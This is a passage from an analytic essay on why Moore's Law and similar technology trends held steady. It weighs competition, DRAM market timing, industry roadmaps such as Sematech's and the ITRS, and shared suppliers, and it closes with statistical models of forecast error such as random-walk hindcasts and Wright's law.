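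The price of solar panels fell by roughly 90% over the 2010s, halving about every three years, as governments subsidised demand and production grew. Kelly had used solar panels as another of his contrasts in 2009, writing that their price was falling steadily but not exponentially. A technology that is not improving exponentially in one year may do so later, so a list of such technologies cannot establish which ones have room to improve.

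Kelly's claim that economics sets the slope also conflicts with one of his own examples. In The Technium, he reports that processor power doubled every 21 months and memory density every 16. At those rates, processor power would grow 52-fold in ten years and memory density 181-fold. He attributes the gap to an intrinsic quality of the technologies, because the same economy paid for both. If he is right, economics does not set the slope by itself. A more defensible version of his view is that economics determines how much effort goes into a technology, and the technology determines how much progress that effort produces.

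Chris Mack's denial that Moore's Law was inevitable fits this version fairly well. HughPickens.com, in *Fifty Years of Moore's Law*, quotes him calling it "an ongoing act of creation by engineers and companies". Mack is surely right that the trend would have stopped if people had stopped working on it. Kelly could agree and still say that, among competing firms, somebody was always going to do the work.

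### Why holdouts fall behind

Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, attributes that last step to competition. He wrote his doctoral thesis on technological determinism, the view that technology shapes society more than society shapes technology. Critics of this view often say that a technology only opens a door. In a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Dafoe answered that "it's military economic competition that forces us through."

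According to this argument, competition can spread a technology even if nobody wants the overall result. Many groups are free to ignore a new technology until one group uses it to gain wealth or military power. The others then have to adopt it too or lose resources to that group. After enough rounds, most of the remaining groups use the technology, whatever they thought of it at first. Dafoe gives the example of farming, which spread even though the health and welfare of the typical person probably got worse for a long time.

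Dafoe developed this view in opposition to social constructivists, historians and sociologists who study inventions in close detail. They find rival visions, dead ends and choices that could have gone another way, and in their account nothing fixed the bicycle's design in advance. He thinks their method suits questions about how particular inventions took shape but cannot explain trends over decades and across countries. The transistor's history supports both views. A French ministry's priorities ended the Paris project, which is the kind of choice constructivists look for, but French industry still needed transistors after the laboratory stopped developing them.

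Competition among chipmakers explains the direction of Moore's Law much better than its rate. It implies that a chipmaker that stays with large, expensive transistors will lose its customers, but it does not determine whether the others will halve the area of a transistor in one year or in five. Dafoe describes Moore's Law as so straight that one can predict it "quite precisely years in advance", but competition could also produce an irregular trend. The explanation also requires that a rival be able to enter the market and do better.

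### How the memory market kept firms in step

The market for DRAM chips pushed firms not just to improve their chips but to do so on a schedule. In the 1970s chipmakers used at least 11 families of circuit design, and firms often had a niche to themselves. By the end of the decade most important products used one family, and one firm's memory chip could replace another's. Buyers then chose mainly by price. A new generation with four times the storage arrived every two or three years, and a large share of customers moved to it.

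A simple calculation shows what lateness cost. Suppose a generation sells for T years, each firm on the market sells the same number of chips every month, and the price falls continuously at rate δ. A firm that starts L years late earns this share of what a punctual firm earns:

(e^(−δL) − e^(−δT)) / (1 − e^(−δT)).

If the price halves every year and a generation lasts three years, a firm that is one year late earns 43% of what a firm that is on time earns, and one that is two years late earns 14%. If unit sales double every year as the price falls, revenue stays level, and the late firm loses only a third of it by being one year late or two thirds by being two years late. In both cases, the late firm has less to spend on the next generation and has made fewer chips from which to learn how to cut costs.

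Trying to leap ahead was also risky. American firms designing the 64-kilobit DRAM around 1980 adopted new methods they would need for the following generation, and almost all of them hit unexpected problems. Japanese firms upgraded their 16-kilobit designs instead and reached the market almost two years before most of the Americans. Motorola and Texas Instruments kept up only by redesigning their chips quickly at great expense. By 1983 Japanese firms had three quarters of the world DRAM market.

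Before Japanese firms entered the market, a delay at a few leading firms could postpone a whole generation of chips, because no one else could supply enough. Having more firms made the schedule more regular. If each firm has an even chance of slipping, and their delays are unrelated, two firms both slip a quarter of the time, but seven firms all slip less than 1% of the time. The American firms' delays were closely related because they had all chosen new methods, and the Japanese firms helped mainly by taking a different approach. Competition among firms with different approaches can therefore make an industry's progress steadier than that of any single firm.

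Japanese firms also cooperated, however. From 1976 to 1979 the Ministry of International Trade and Industry brought five electronics companies together in a research programme and paid 40% of the cost, about a quarter of a billion dollars. In the 16-kilobit generation, two Japanese firms had started by making chips of American design. American firms that were late lost out to their rivals, but the Japanese firms were able to compete because they had coordinated their research and borrowed from American designs.

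The historian Christophe Lécuyer found that firms advanced at different speeds within a narrow band. *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* presents Moore's Law as partly a weapon Moore used to sell Intel's chips and outdo its competitors. Moore recalled that once the industry had settled into a new process generation every three years, Intel began to aim for one every two years to get ahead. If each generation doubles density, that raises yearly growth from 26% to 41%. After twelve years, density has grown 64-fold at the faster firm and 16-fold at the slower one. Few customers would accept a fourfold gap, so a slow firm has to speed up, find another market or leave. This pressure explains why firms advance at similar speeds, but not what sets the overall pace.

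Firms passed competitive pressure on to their staff. Odlyzko, who worked at AT&T Bell Labs, said that managers told a thousand researchers to double the performance of the company's microprocessors in 18 months or lose their jobs. He said the managers wanted to keep up with competitors, and did not ask for something that would leapfrog them.

### When one firm could set a slower pace

Disk drives improved more slowly without this pressure. IBM held the patents, which let it keep to a comfortable 25% improvement a year from 1956 to 1991. Other companies didn't begin to sell smaller disks until the early 1980s. These stored less per unit of area at first but improved much faster. The table compares IBM's old pace with its 1990 target of 60% and the 100% that the industry passed by the late 1990s.

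| Growth in density per year | Doubling time in years | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3.1 | 9-fold |
| 60% | 1.5 | 110-fold |
| 100% | 1.0 | 1,024-fold |

At 25% a year, disk density rises about 2,500-fold in 35 years. At 60% a year, the same increase would have taken less than 17 years. Some of the later speed may have come from discoveries that IBM could not have made in 1960, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the patents. But the timing suggests that faster improvement was possible for years before anyone had a reason to pursue it.

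This fits poorly with Kelly's claim that such trends don't waver when people try to shift them, because IBM and its rivals shifted this one by a factor of four. In his thought experiment about a conspiracy to stop Moore's Law, Kelly also argues that a single maverick could break ranks and restart the race, but in disks the mavericks took about 25 years to arrive. On the other hand, a perfectly steady 25% a year, set by one company for its own convenience, would look like a law of nature on a chart.

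### The rising price of a steady rate

Kryder guessed that a disk maker could double the growth rate of density for less than twice the research money. Even if that is true at a given moment, the same spending may not keep producing the same growth rate. Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, estimated how research effort in chips changed between 1971 and 2014. They added up the research spending of chipmakers and their equipment suppliers, then divided it by the wages of highly skilled workers to get an effective number of researchers. That number rose 18-fold, while transistor counts grew at about 35% a year, compounded continuously, which is a doubling every two years. Each researcher therefore contributed about an eighteenth as much to the growth rate in 2014 as in 1971.

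This gives a value for r, the strength of returns in the extended version of Kurzweil's model. If W is the transistor count and N is research effort, the growth rate of W is kN × W^(r−1), which stays constant only if N grows in proportion to W^(1−r). Over 43 years, ln W rose by 0.35 × 43 = 15.1 and ln N rose by ln 18 = 2.9, so 1 − r is 2.9/15.1, or 0.19, and r is about 0.8. Each doubling of the transistor count therefore needed about 14% more research effort than the one before (2^0.19 ≈ 1.14).

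The measure is open to several objections. Company research budgets also pay for things that add no transistors, such as better processor designs, and rival firms repeat one another's work. If it takes four times the spending to get twice the useful research, an 18-fold rise in spending amounts to only a 4.2-fold rise in useful research, and productivity has fallen much less. Bloom and colleagues also count a doubling as the same amount of progress whether it adds two thousand transistors or two billion. Counting the transistors added would instead show research productivity rising sharply. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2025) dispute the broader conclusion in *Growth Is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, because they find that researchers at American firms now produce more patents each than they used to.

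The percentage scale is the right one for asking what kept the curve straight, because the curve is straight on that scale. On that scale, the finding is hard to reconcile with the view that silicon improved at its own pace, since the industry kept up the rate of improvement by hiring more and more people. Shared incentives explain where the money came from. Cheaper chips attracted new buyers, sales grew, and firms that spent a steady share of sales on research could afford more of it. But these incentives do not explain why spending grew just fast enough to offset the rising difficulty. If the market had grown more slowly, or difficulty had risen less evenly, the curve would have bent under the same competition.

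### How independent was Soviet chipmaking?

Kelly guessed that a world with a Soviet-style system would also have discovered Moore's Law, only more slowly. The Soviet Union had good physicists, a strong military need for electronics and limited access to Western technology, so its record is the closest thing to a second, independent history of computing.

Early Soviet computing work was partly independent. Sergei Lebedev's group in Kyiv had a stored-program computer running by 1951, with little access to the details of Western machines, and Lebedev later designed fast computers that were not copies of American ones. In 1962 Yuri Osokin designed a germanium integrated circuit at a factory in Riga. But Texas Instruments had announced Kilby's integrated circuit three years earlier, so Osokin could at least have known that one was possible.

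After that, the Soviet industry mostly copied. Chris Miller writes in his history *Chip War* (2022) that an engineer named Boris Malin returned from studying in the United States with a Texas Instruments chip, and that Alexander Shokin, the official in charge of Soviet microelectronics, ordered an exact copy. At the end of the 1960s, the government chose to clone IBM's System/360 for its main line of computers, and Soviet factories later made a version of Intel's 8080 processor.

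A chipmaker that copies another at a constant lag progresses at the same rate. If the leader doubles its component count every two years and the copier stays five years behind, the copier's count also doubles every two years, and the leader's chips always have 2^2.5, or about 5.7, times as many components. The two lines run parallel on a logarithmic chart, which looks like convergence on a rate, but the copier's rate comes from the leader's. So Soviet chips after the early 1960s can't count as independent support for Moore's Law, however regular their progress.

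The Soviet chips fit Dafoe's mechanism, which requires only that rivals adopt a technology, not that they invent it. Soviet leaders wanted chips because the American armed forces had them. The lag is also consistent with the evidence from the memory market about lateness, since a Soviet factory with a guaranteed military customer lost little by being five years behind. Western export controls are a competing explanation for the lag, because they kept the Soviet Union from getting the best manufacturing equipment, and their effect is hard to separate from that of the guaranteed customer.

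## Coordination through expectations, roadmaps and common suppliers

Soviet factories kept pace by copying Western chips. Western firms designed their own, but they bought machines and materials from many of the same suppliers, and from the 1990s they also planned around the same published dates. Firms that share a timetable can improve at the same rate even if the technology has no natural rate of progress.

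### Why a new generation has to arrive all at once

A chip factory coats a wafer with a light-sensitive film and projects a pattern onto it through a mask, the stencil for one layer of the circuit. It then etches away whatever the film leaves bare, adds new material and starts on the next layer. In *Moore's Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends*, the economist Kenneth Flamm (2004) describes the printing step, lithography, as the pacing technology for the whole process. But a finer lithography machine is useless unless the film, masks and etching equipment can also handle the finer pattern, and designers have software that can cope with twice as many transistors.

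This makes any schedule fragile. Suppose a new generation depends on eight technologies, each with a 90% chance of being ready on the planned date, independently of the rest. The chance that all eight are ready is 0.9⁸, or 43%. To raise it to 90%, each technology would need an almost 99% chance.

Suppliers also gain little by being early. A company that finishes a new etching machine a year before the matching lithography machine exists has to wait a year for customers. If every supplier expects the next generation to take three years, none has much reason to finish in two, so it takes three. If they all expected two years, and that were technically possible, it would take two by the same reasoning. More than one schedule can therefore sustain itself, and a widely known forecast helps the industry settle on one.

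Chipmakers came to depend more on outsiders as they gave up long-range research. Mody notes in IEEE Spectrum that Moore led this change. Fairchild and Intel kept their researchers close to the factory floor, where they could turn results into products within months, and the young Intel left basic research to companies such as IBM and RCA. As other chipmakers did the same, long-range research passed to equipment makers, universities and governments, which had to know years in advance what chipmakers would want.

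### How a forecast became a schedule

Carver Mead thought Moore's Law was about people's belief in it, and he did much to spread that belief. Kyu's *Semiconductor Technology Roadmaps* credits him with popularising Moore's plots in the early 1970s as evidence that chips would go on growing more complex for a long time. By 1996 Moore was calling the law more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy, because everyone in the industry knew that a firm that didn't keep pace with it would fall behind its competitors.

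In *Knowing Machines* (1996), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie argued that many technological trends, including Moore's Law, persist partly because engineers and investors expect them to and plan accordingly. He called Moore's Law "a belief that has become self-fulfilling". He was responding to economists who had written of "natural trajectories", as if a technology followed a set path once launched.

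MacKenzie's best evidence comes from supercomputers. From the mid-1960s to the early 1980s, designers roughly agreed that speeds would rise tenfold every five years, which is a doubling every 18 months. The designer of the ETA10 told MacKenzie that, because of this estimate, the machine had to be ten times as fast as its predecessor. A chip expert expected components to become about four times as fast, so the designer got the remaining factor of 2.5 by using several processors at once.

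The expected rate also limited how much improvement designers aimed for. A more ambitious target would have raised both the risk of failure and the price, and few supercomputers cost more than $20 million. Expectations therefore discouraged large departures from the trend in either direction, which helps to explain why the curve was smooth.

There was less evidence for chips themselves. MacKenzie had not yet interviewed Seymour Cray, the leading supercomputer designer, and complained that almost nobody had published research on what determined the pace of Moore's Law. Flamm later applied a similar idea to memory chips, suggesting that firms kept to the timetable through the 1980s because they believed their competitors would, even though they might have made more profit if they had all slowed down.

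Expectations did not fully determine the pace of progress, however. DRAM makers quadrupled chip capacity about every three years, or doubled it about every 18 months. If Moore's 1975 forecast had simply fulfilled itself, they would have slowed to a doubling every two years. MacKenzie accepts that prophecies can fail, noting that many people in the 1960s expected airliners to keep getting faster.

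### From Sematech to the international roadmap

In 1987 the US Defense Science Board warned that American chipmakers were losing ground, mainly to Japanese competitors, so fast that national security was at risk. The government agreed to pay half of the $200 million annual budget of Sematech, a research consortium of American chipmakers. NEC, a Japanese company with a factory in the United States, tried to join in 1988, but Sematech turned it away.

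Sematech's planning began with a series of workshops in 1987 and 1988. Spencer and Seidel's *International Technology Roadmaps* describes these as the first roadmaps for semiconductor technology. The lithography group saw that new machines took so long to develop that chipmakers had to choose a method soon if they wanted 0.35-micrometre lines by 1993. The options it listed included X-rays, but in 1994 the industry decided to extend an existing optical method to that size.

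A federal advisory committee then asked whether the United States could get about one generation ahead of current forecasts by 2000. Nearly 100 people from companies, universities and government worked on the question in 1991. Many in the industry believed that the technology could move faster but doubted that the extra speed would be profitable. The committee passed the work to the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade body whose technology committee Moore chaired. In November 1992 about 200 specialists met in Texas and drew up a 15-year roadmap. Nearly 300 took part in the next roadmap, in 1994.

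Sematech got a new chief executive, William Spencer, in 1992 and adopted a new strategy. Its aim, according to *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination* (Flamm, 2009), was to cut the interval between generations from three years to two. Federal funding ended in 1996, and by 1999 the consortium had reorganised to include foreign chipmakers.

In 1998 the American association invited Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan to help write the roadmap, which became the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors. Antitrust authorities might normally object to rivals planning the pace of their industry together, but a 1984 American law gave registered research consortia partial protection. The last edition was dated 2015 and came out in 2016. The first report of its successor, the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, came out in 2017 with a broader agenda.

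### What the roadmaps contained

*Introduction to Technology Roadmapping* (Garcia, 1997) defines a technology roadmap as a plan that sets common performance targets, lists the alternative technologies and milestones for reaching them, and lays out a shared path for research. The semiconductor roadmaps began with a table of dates. The 1994 edition scheduled memory chips with 64 million bits and 0.35-micrometre features for 1995, and chips with 64 billion bits and 0.07-micrometre features for 2010. It projected an 85-fold fall in the cost of a bit over that period.

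Working groups then calculated what each part of the process would have to achieve. The 1992 roadmap divided up the cost of processing a wafer, with 35% for lithography and 25% for etching and metal wiring. Later editions coloured each requirement by how ready the technology was. White meant that manufacturers had a solution and were refining it, yellow that a solution was known, and red that nobody had one. Engineers called the red area the "red brick wall". In the 2001 edition, the red area for DRAM cell size began 12 years ahead, and researchers had found a solution by 2013. In the 2017 edition, it began four years ahead.

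The 15-year range covered five generations at the old three-year pace. Companies were expected to pay for the development of the nearest two themselves. Industry, universities and governments would share research on the next two, and universities, government laboratories and consortia would lead the search for ideas beyond that. The roadmaps contained no market forecasts or funding plans, and they named no preferred solution, to avoid biasing the search. Companies used them to set development plans and rank investments. The 1992 edition found that the industry was neglecting design and testing, and Sematech's board started new projects on both.

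These documents take Moore's Law as a premise, so they can't serve as independent expert support for it. Spencer and Seidel report that in 1994 many experts doubted the trend could last another 15 years. The participants could not agree on how it would slow, so the coordinating committee planned for it to continue.

The roadmap targets influenced engineers, but later editions relaxed those targets when engineers fell behind. The 2001 edition set a target of 0.038 square micrometres for a DRAM cell in 2005. The 2003 edition raised this to 0.048 and the 2005 edition to 0.051, about a third larger than the original target.

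### Did coordination speed up the 1990s?

A new generation of lithography had typically arrived every three years, and the 1994 roadmap kept that interval. Flamm reports that the 0.25-micrometre generation came a year early. The 1997 roadmap scheduled the 0.18-micrometre generation for two years after that one, and the industry stayed on the faster cycle. The table compares the 1994 roadmap's dates for the first DRAM shipments with Kyu's dates for Intel's processors.

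| Feature size in micrometres | 1994 roadmap | Intel processors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 1995 | March 1995 |
| 0.25 | 1998 | January 1998 |
| 0.18 | 2001 | October 1999 |
| 0.13 | 2004 | July 2001 |
| 0.10 (Intel: 0.09) | 2007 | May 2004 |
| 0.07 (Intel: 0.065) | 2010 | January 2006 |

Intel ended up about four years ahead of the 1994 plan. But according to these dates, its 0.25-micrometre processors arrived on schedule, not a year early, so the speed-up began one generation later than Flamm says.

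The change from a three-year cycle to a two-year one depends on whose products one dates. Intel's processors went from 1.5 micrometres in October 1985 to 0.35 in March 1995. If a 30% reduction counts as one generation, that is about four generations at 2.3 years each. The average from 1995 to 2006 was also 2.3 years, so Intel's processors show no overall acceleration between the two periods. This does not refute Flamm, who was describing the industry's lithography cycle. Manufacturers usually introduced new methods in memory chips first, so Intel may have spent part of the earlier decade catching up.

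### What a shorter cycle did to prices

Flamm's argument about prices starts from a simple identity:

cost per component = processing cost per unit of area × area per component.

Each generation's finer lines halve the area per component. In DRAM, better design cut the area by roughly another 30%, to 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 of its previous value. If the cost of processing a given area of silicon stays constant, the cost per component falls in the same proportion. That is a fall of 30% a year if a generation lasts three years, or 41% a year if it lasts two.

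The 30 per cent figure matches the average annual fall in DRAM prices from 1974 to 1995, but the match is not a fully independent check, because Flamm had used DRAM to estimate the saving from design. After 1995, prices fell much faster than the two-year cycle can explain.

| Change in quality-adjusted price per year | 1991–1995 | 1995–1999 | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microprocessors | −40% | −62% | −52% |
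| DRAM | −8% | −53% | −35% |
| Diodes and other single devices | +4% | −9% | −3% |

Shortening the cycle from three years to two adds 11 percentage points to the predicted annual fall in prices. The actual annual fall increased by 22 points for microprocessors and 46 for DRAM. Flamm attributes the rest of the increase to temporary causes, including swings in demand, stronger competition and shorter product lives. Diode prices support this, because diodes gain little from finer lithography but also began to get cheaper. DRAM prices had hardly fallen in the early 1990s, so part of their later steep fall was a delayed correction. Over the whole period, DRAM prices fell by 35% a year, between the rates Flamm calculates for the three-year and two-year cycles.

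### Coordination or competition?

Flamm helped devise the American policy of opening Sematech to foreign firms, so he had some stake in its success. But he gives coordination only part of the credit. Korean firms had become major chipmakers by the 1990s and Taiwanese firms were growing fast, which gave American companies a strong reason to hurry with or without a roadmap.

The order of events is mixed evidence that coordination caused the speed-up. Sematech adopted its two-year goal before the pace changed, which fits that explanation. But the published roadmap of 1994 still had three-year intervals, so anyone planning from it alone would have been too slow. The 1997 edition used the faster pace only after the industry had begun to achieve it.

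Competition alone does not easily explain the timing. American and Japanese firms competed fiercely over memory chips in the 1980s, yet the three-year cycle continued. A chipmaker that wanted to go faster still needed lithography machines, masks and materials that other companies had to develop. Sematech worked on this problem, mostly by bringing suppliers together with its members and setting standards. Flamm also points out that the announcement alone might have been enough, because suppliers had reason to believe in a date named by a large group of customers. It may be impossible to separate that effect from the effect of the joint work.

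Competition better explains why the industry did not slow down again. Some people in the industry wanted longer intervals between generations so that firms could earn more from each expensive one. The 1999 roadmap called for a return to three-year intervals, and Flamm had warned that "what the roadmap gives, the roadmap can also take away". But firms ignored the roadmap and introduced the 0.13-micrometre generation in 2001, two years after the previous one, because no company wanted to slow down while its rivals might keep going.

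Coordination could therefore help firms do what each already wanted to do, but it could not easily make them hold back. The two explanations also overlap, because the roadmaps were a competitive tool. *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* argues that managing them skilfully helped Intel dominate the industry until the mid-2010s.

### Fewer manufacturers and one lithography supplier

Rising costs have since reduced the number of firms that could depart from the common path. MacKenzie wrote in 1996 that the world had twenty state-of-the-art chip factories, each costing about $1 billion. By 2015, according to Kyu, a new one cost $14 billion. Many companies stopped building advanced factories and paid specialists to make their chips. The first such specialist, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), opened in 1987 with processes two generations behind the best and caught up in about ten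 years.

In 2025 and 2026 only TSMC, Samsung and Intel were manufacturing the most advanced processors. All three print the finest layers with extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which uses light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, down from 193 nanometres in the previous machines. They buy the equipment from the Dutch company ASML, the only commercial supplier. In 2012 all three bought shares in ASML and agreed to help pay for its research, so direct rivals were funding the same future tool. Export controls keep Chinese chipmakers from buying EUV machines, so they make their most advanced chips with older equipment.

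A shared supplier can delay everyone at once. EUV reached mass production about a decade later than the industry had once planned, and no leading chipmaker could get it sooner from another supplier. If there had been several unrelated suppliers, a delay at one might have made its customers lose their lead, while chipmakers supplied by the others kept the industry's best chips on schedule.

Firms that buy from the same supplier can still move at different times. Samsung and TSMC were using EUV in volume production by 2019, but Intel waited until 2023 and lost its lead in manufacturing. By the end of 2025, all three had started production of what they regard as roughly the same generation. ASML largely determines how soon chipmakers can print finer lines, but each firm decides when to buy the machines and has to make them work.

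### How many independent observations?

If twenty chipmakers all improve at the same rate, that looks like twenty pieces of evidence that the rate is natural. It is much less if they share a target and tools. Suppose n firms' rates of progress vary equally, with variance σ², and any two of them have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average is

σ² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n.

For n independent firms it would be σ²/n. The correlated firms are therefore worth only

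n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With twenty firms and a correlation of 0.8, this comes to 1.2. With a correlation of 0.3 it is 3. However many firms there are, the result never exceeds 1/ρ. These correlations are only illustrations, but chipmakers that plan from one roadmap and buy the same machines are likely to have a high one. Most of the agreement among them since the 1990s is therefore weak evidence of technological convergence.

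Coordination around forecasts and roadmaps cannot explain the progress that came before them. Component counts were already doubling every year before Moore published his forecast, and the cost of computing had been falling quickly since the 1940s. The industry had no industry-wide roadmap before the Sematech workshops of 1987.

A trend can also continue when hardly anyone believes in it. The US Air Force's 1953 chart of rising speeds was probably not a self-fulfilling prophecy, a possibility raised in The Technium. The Soviet engineers who launched Sputnik on the predicted date were working in secret and had no reason to follow an American chart.

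## How wrong an extrapolation should expect to be

The US Air Force's chart of speed records pointed to almost the right year for the first satellite, but one success is a poor guide to how far to trust a trend line. A fair test needs many forecasts, including failed ones. Researchers can generate these by hindcasting, which means extending a trend using only the data available at some past date, then comparing the result with what happened next. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, did this for 53 technologies, from transistors to beer, and derived a formula for the expected size of the errors.

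### How errors accumulate

The simplest way to extend an exponential trend is to fit a straight line to the logarithm of cost and continue it. A bad year then has no lasting effect, because the next year's forecast returns to the line. Farmer and Lafond instead treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by a fixed amount, the drift, plus a random shock, and the next year's change starts from the new level. If a shortage makes chips 20% more expensive than expected, all later prices in the model are also 20% higher than they would have been.

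In symbols,

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ,

where yₜ is the natural logarithm of cost in year t, μ is the drift (negative when costs fall) and nₜ is that year's shock. The standard deviation of the shocks is K. If K is 0.2, costs typically land about 20% above or below where the drift alone would have put them.

To forecast τ years ahead, one starts from the latest cost and assumes that every year will bring the average change of the past m years. New shocks will push the cost away from this path. The variances of independent shocks add up, so τ years of them contribute K²τ. The forecaster has also misjudged the drift, because the past m changes contained shocks of their own. An average of m changes has a variance of K²/m. The forecast repeats the same mistake in each of the τ years, which multiplies the error by τ and its variance by τ², giving K²τ²/m. Together,

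variance of the error in log cost = K²(τ + τ²/m).

The two contributions are equal when τ = m. With 20 years of data, future shocks cause most of the error in a 10-year forecast, while misestimating the drift causes most of it in a 30-year one.

If log cost falls by 0.35 a year, cost falls by 30% a year and halves about every two years. With K = 0.2 and m = 20, a forecast ten years ahead has a variance of 0.2² × (10 + 10²/20) = 0.6 and a standard deviation of √0.6, or 0.77. Because the forecast is of log cost, one standard deviation is a factor of e^0.77, or 2.2, in cost. At this rate, the trend implies a 33-fold fall in cost over ten years, and about two times in three the actual fall should be between 15-fold and 72-fold. For a forecast 30 years ahead, the variance is 0.2² × (30 + 30²/20) = 3, and one standard deviation is a factor of 5.7.

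The same errors look much smaller when expressed as dates. Log cost falls by 0.35 a year, so an error of 0.77 corresponds to 0.77/0.35, or 2.2 years, and the 30-year error of 1.73 corresponds to 4.9 years. A forecaster can be wrong by a factor of five or six about how much a dollar will buy in 30 years, but wrong by only five years about when it will buy a given amount. The conversion is approximate, and delays tend to be longer than head starts because slow progress also takes longer to close the remaining gap.

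### What the hindcasts showed

Farmer and Lafond took most of their data from a collection at the Santa Fe Institute. In the main test they used only six consecutive years of costs, which give five yearly changes (m = 5), to forecast every later year in the record. Repeating this from every possible starting year gave 8,212 forecasts, of which 6,391 were for 20 years ahead or less. They divided each error by an estimate of that technology's K so they could pool the errors for steady products such as milk and erratic ones such as memory chips.

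The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond attributed the excess to autocorrelation, meaning that a good year tends to follow another good year. Averaging prices over each year can itself produce some autocorrelation, since a price cut in December shows up mostly in the next year's average.

In their extended model, a fraction θ of each shock carries over into the following year's change. A shock therefore ends up moving cost by 1 + θ times its original size, and its long-run variance is (1 + θ)² times as large. The yearly changes from which one estimates K have a variance only 1 + θ² times that of the original shocks. Over long horizons and with long records, autocorrelation therefore multiplies the variance in the simple formula by about

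(1 + θ)² / (1 + θ²).

A θ of 0.63 makes this 1.9. That value was chosen because it matched the observed errors well, so it may also be making up for other problems, such as trends that changed partway through. The average θ measured in the separate technologies was only 0.25, which gives 1.5, so directly measured autocorrelation explains about half of the excess. Farmer and Lafond think θ probably differs between technologies, but most of their records are too short to measure it for each one.

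They also found that technologies that improve faster are less predictable, with K roughly equal to 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly fall in log cost. For a fall of 0.35, K would be 0.29, so the worked example describes an unusually steady technology. The table shows one standard deviation under less favourable assumptions, still with 20 years of data.

| Assumptions | Cost error, 10 years | Date error, 10 years | Cost error, 30 years | Date error, 30 years |
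|---|---|---|---|---|
| K = 0.2, no autocorrelation | factor of 2.2 | 2.2 years | factor of 5.7 | 4.9 years |
| K = 0.2, θ = 0.63 | factor of 2.8 | 3.0 years | factor of 10 | 6.7 years |
| K = 0.29, θ = 0.63 | factor of 4.5 | 4.3 years | factor of 30 | 9.7 years |

The error bar on a 30-year forecast for a technology that improves as fast as chips should therefore be closer to ten years either way than to five, and about one such forecast in three would still miss by more than that.

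Faster progress makes dates only slightly easier to predict, because the noise grows almost in proportion to the drift. Transistor costs fell by 0.50 a year with a K of 0.24, while DRAM costs fell by 0.45 with a K of 0.38. With 20 years of data, the simple formula gives a ten-year date error of 1.9 years for transistors, 3.3 years for DRAM, and 5.8 years for solar panels, which improved far more slowly.

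Forecasts based on longer records had smaller errors, at least up to 16 yearly changes, as expected if drifts are fairly stable. At horizons beyond about 11 years, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast. This suggests that long extrapolations tend to overestimate progress, though few technologies have records long enough to test it.

### Time or production?

A time trend treats progress as something that arrives with the calendar. In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright proposed production as the driver instead. Under Wright's law, unit cost falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling of cumulative production, the total number of units ever made. If x is cumulative production, then

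cost = B × x^(−w),

where B and w are constants. Each doubling of x multiplies cost by 2^(−w). For DRAM w is about 0.68, so each doubling cut the cost by 38%. The usual explanation is that people learn by making things.

The two rules are hard to tell apart because production usually grows exponentially too. Suppose cumulative production grows as x = A exp(gt) while cost falls as exp(−at). Substituting t = ln(x/A)/g from the first equation into the second makes cost proportional to x^(−a/g). This is Wright's law with w = a/g, and it would appear in the data even if production had no effect on cost. The logarithm of DRAM cost fell by 0.446 a year and the logarithm of cumulative production rose by 0.634, so a/g is 0.70, close to the w of 0.68 measured directly.

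Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared six forecasting rules on 62 technologies, each with 10 to 39 years of data. The rules were a time trend, Wright's law, Wright's law with a one-year lag, a rule based on each year's output, and two rules that combine different causes. They fitted each rule to the data before a given year and scored its forecasts for later years, which gave 37,745 forecast errors.

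Wright's law forecast best, with the time trend close behind. The time trend did slightly worse at long horizons, but the difference was only borderline statistically significant. A rule that combined time with cumulative production fitted past data well but forecast so erratically that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. Typical errors were about 1.5-fold after 10 years and nearly threefold after 20. The choice of technology affected error size about ten times as much as the choice of rule.

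*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) repeated the comparison on 51 technologies, using the random-walk approach for both rules. Wright's law was again only slightly more accurate. This is a weak result for Wright's law, because its hindcasts used actual production figures from later years, which a real forecaster would also have to predict.

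Lafond and colleagues explain that knowing future production helped so little because cumulative production includes everything made in the past, so one unusual year hardly changes it. DRAM output had a yearly volatility of 0.25, but its cumulative output had a volatility of only 0.13. For many chemicals, the volatility of cumulative output was below 0.01. When cumulative production grows this smoothly, it tracks time so closely that its separate effect can't be measured unless production fluctuates a great deal.

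The agreement between these tests is weaker evidence than it seems, because they mostly used the same database and shared some authors. *Forecasting technological progress* (Lafond, 2025) reviews a decade of such models and presents them as the work of a single Oxford institute. In an earlier comparison by the researcher Stephan Alberth, Wright's law performed far better than a time trend.

None of these tests shows that production causes costs to fall. Falling costs can also increase production, since people buy more of something when it gets cheaper. Lafond and colleagues cite studies of technologies that improved substantially before production had grown much, which a theory of learning by making does not easily explain.

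The choice between the time trend and Wright's law matters most if demand stalls. The cost of transistors fell by 0.50 a year while cumulative production grew by 0.58. If yearly output had then stayed level for ten years, cost would still have fallen by a factor of nearly 150 under the time trend. Cumulative production would have grown only 6.8-fold (1 + 0.58 × 10), so under Wright's law, with a w of 0.85, cost would have fallen only fivefold. If production had stopped, cost would not have fallen any further under Wright's law. Faster growth in demand would speed up progress under Wright's law but not under the time trend.

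Nagy and colleagues could not run this test because their database had too few technologies whose production departed from exponential growth. *Moore's law, Wright's law and the Countdown to Exponential Space* (Berleant, Kodali and colleagues, 2021) provides one small example, fitting both rules to satellite lifespans. The number of satellites reaching the end of their lives each year rose quickly and then levelled off, and the two fitted curves give different projections from there. The data are a poor basis for choosing between the rules because they leave out the 43% of satellites still listed as in orbit, some of which have stopped working.

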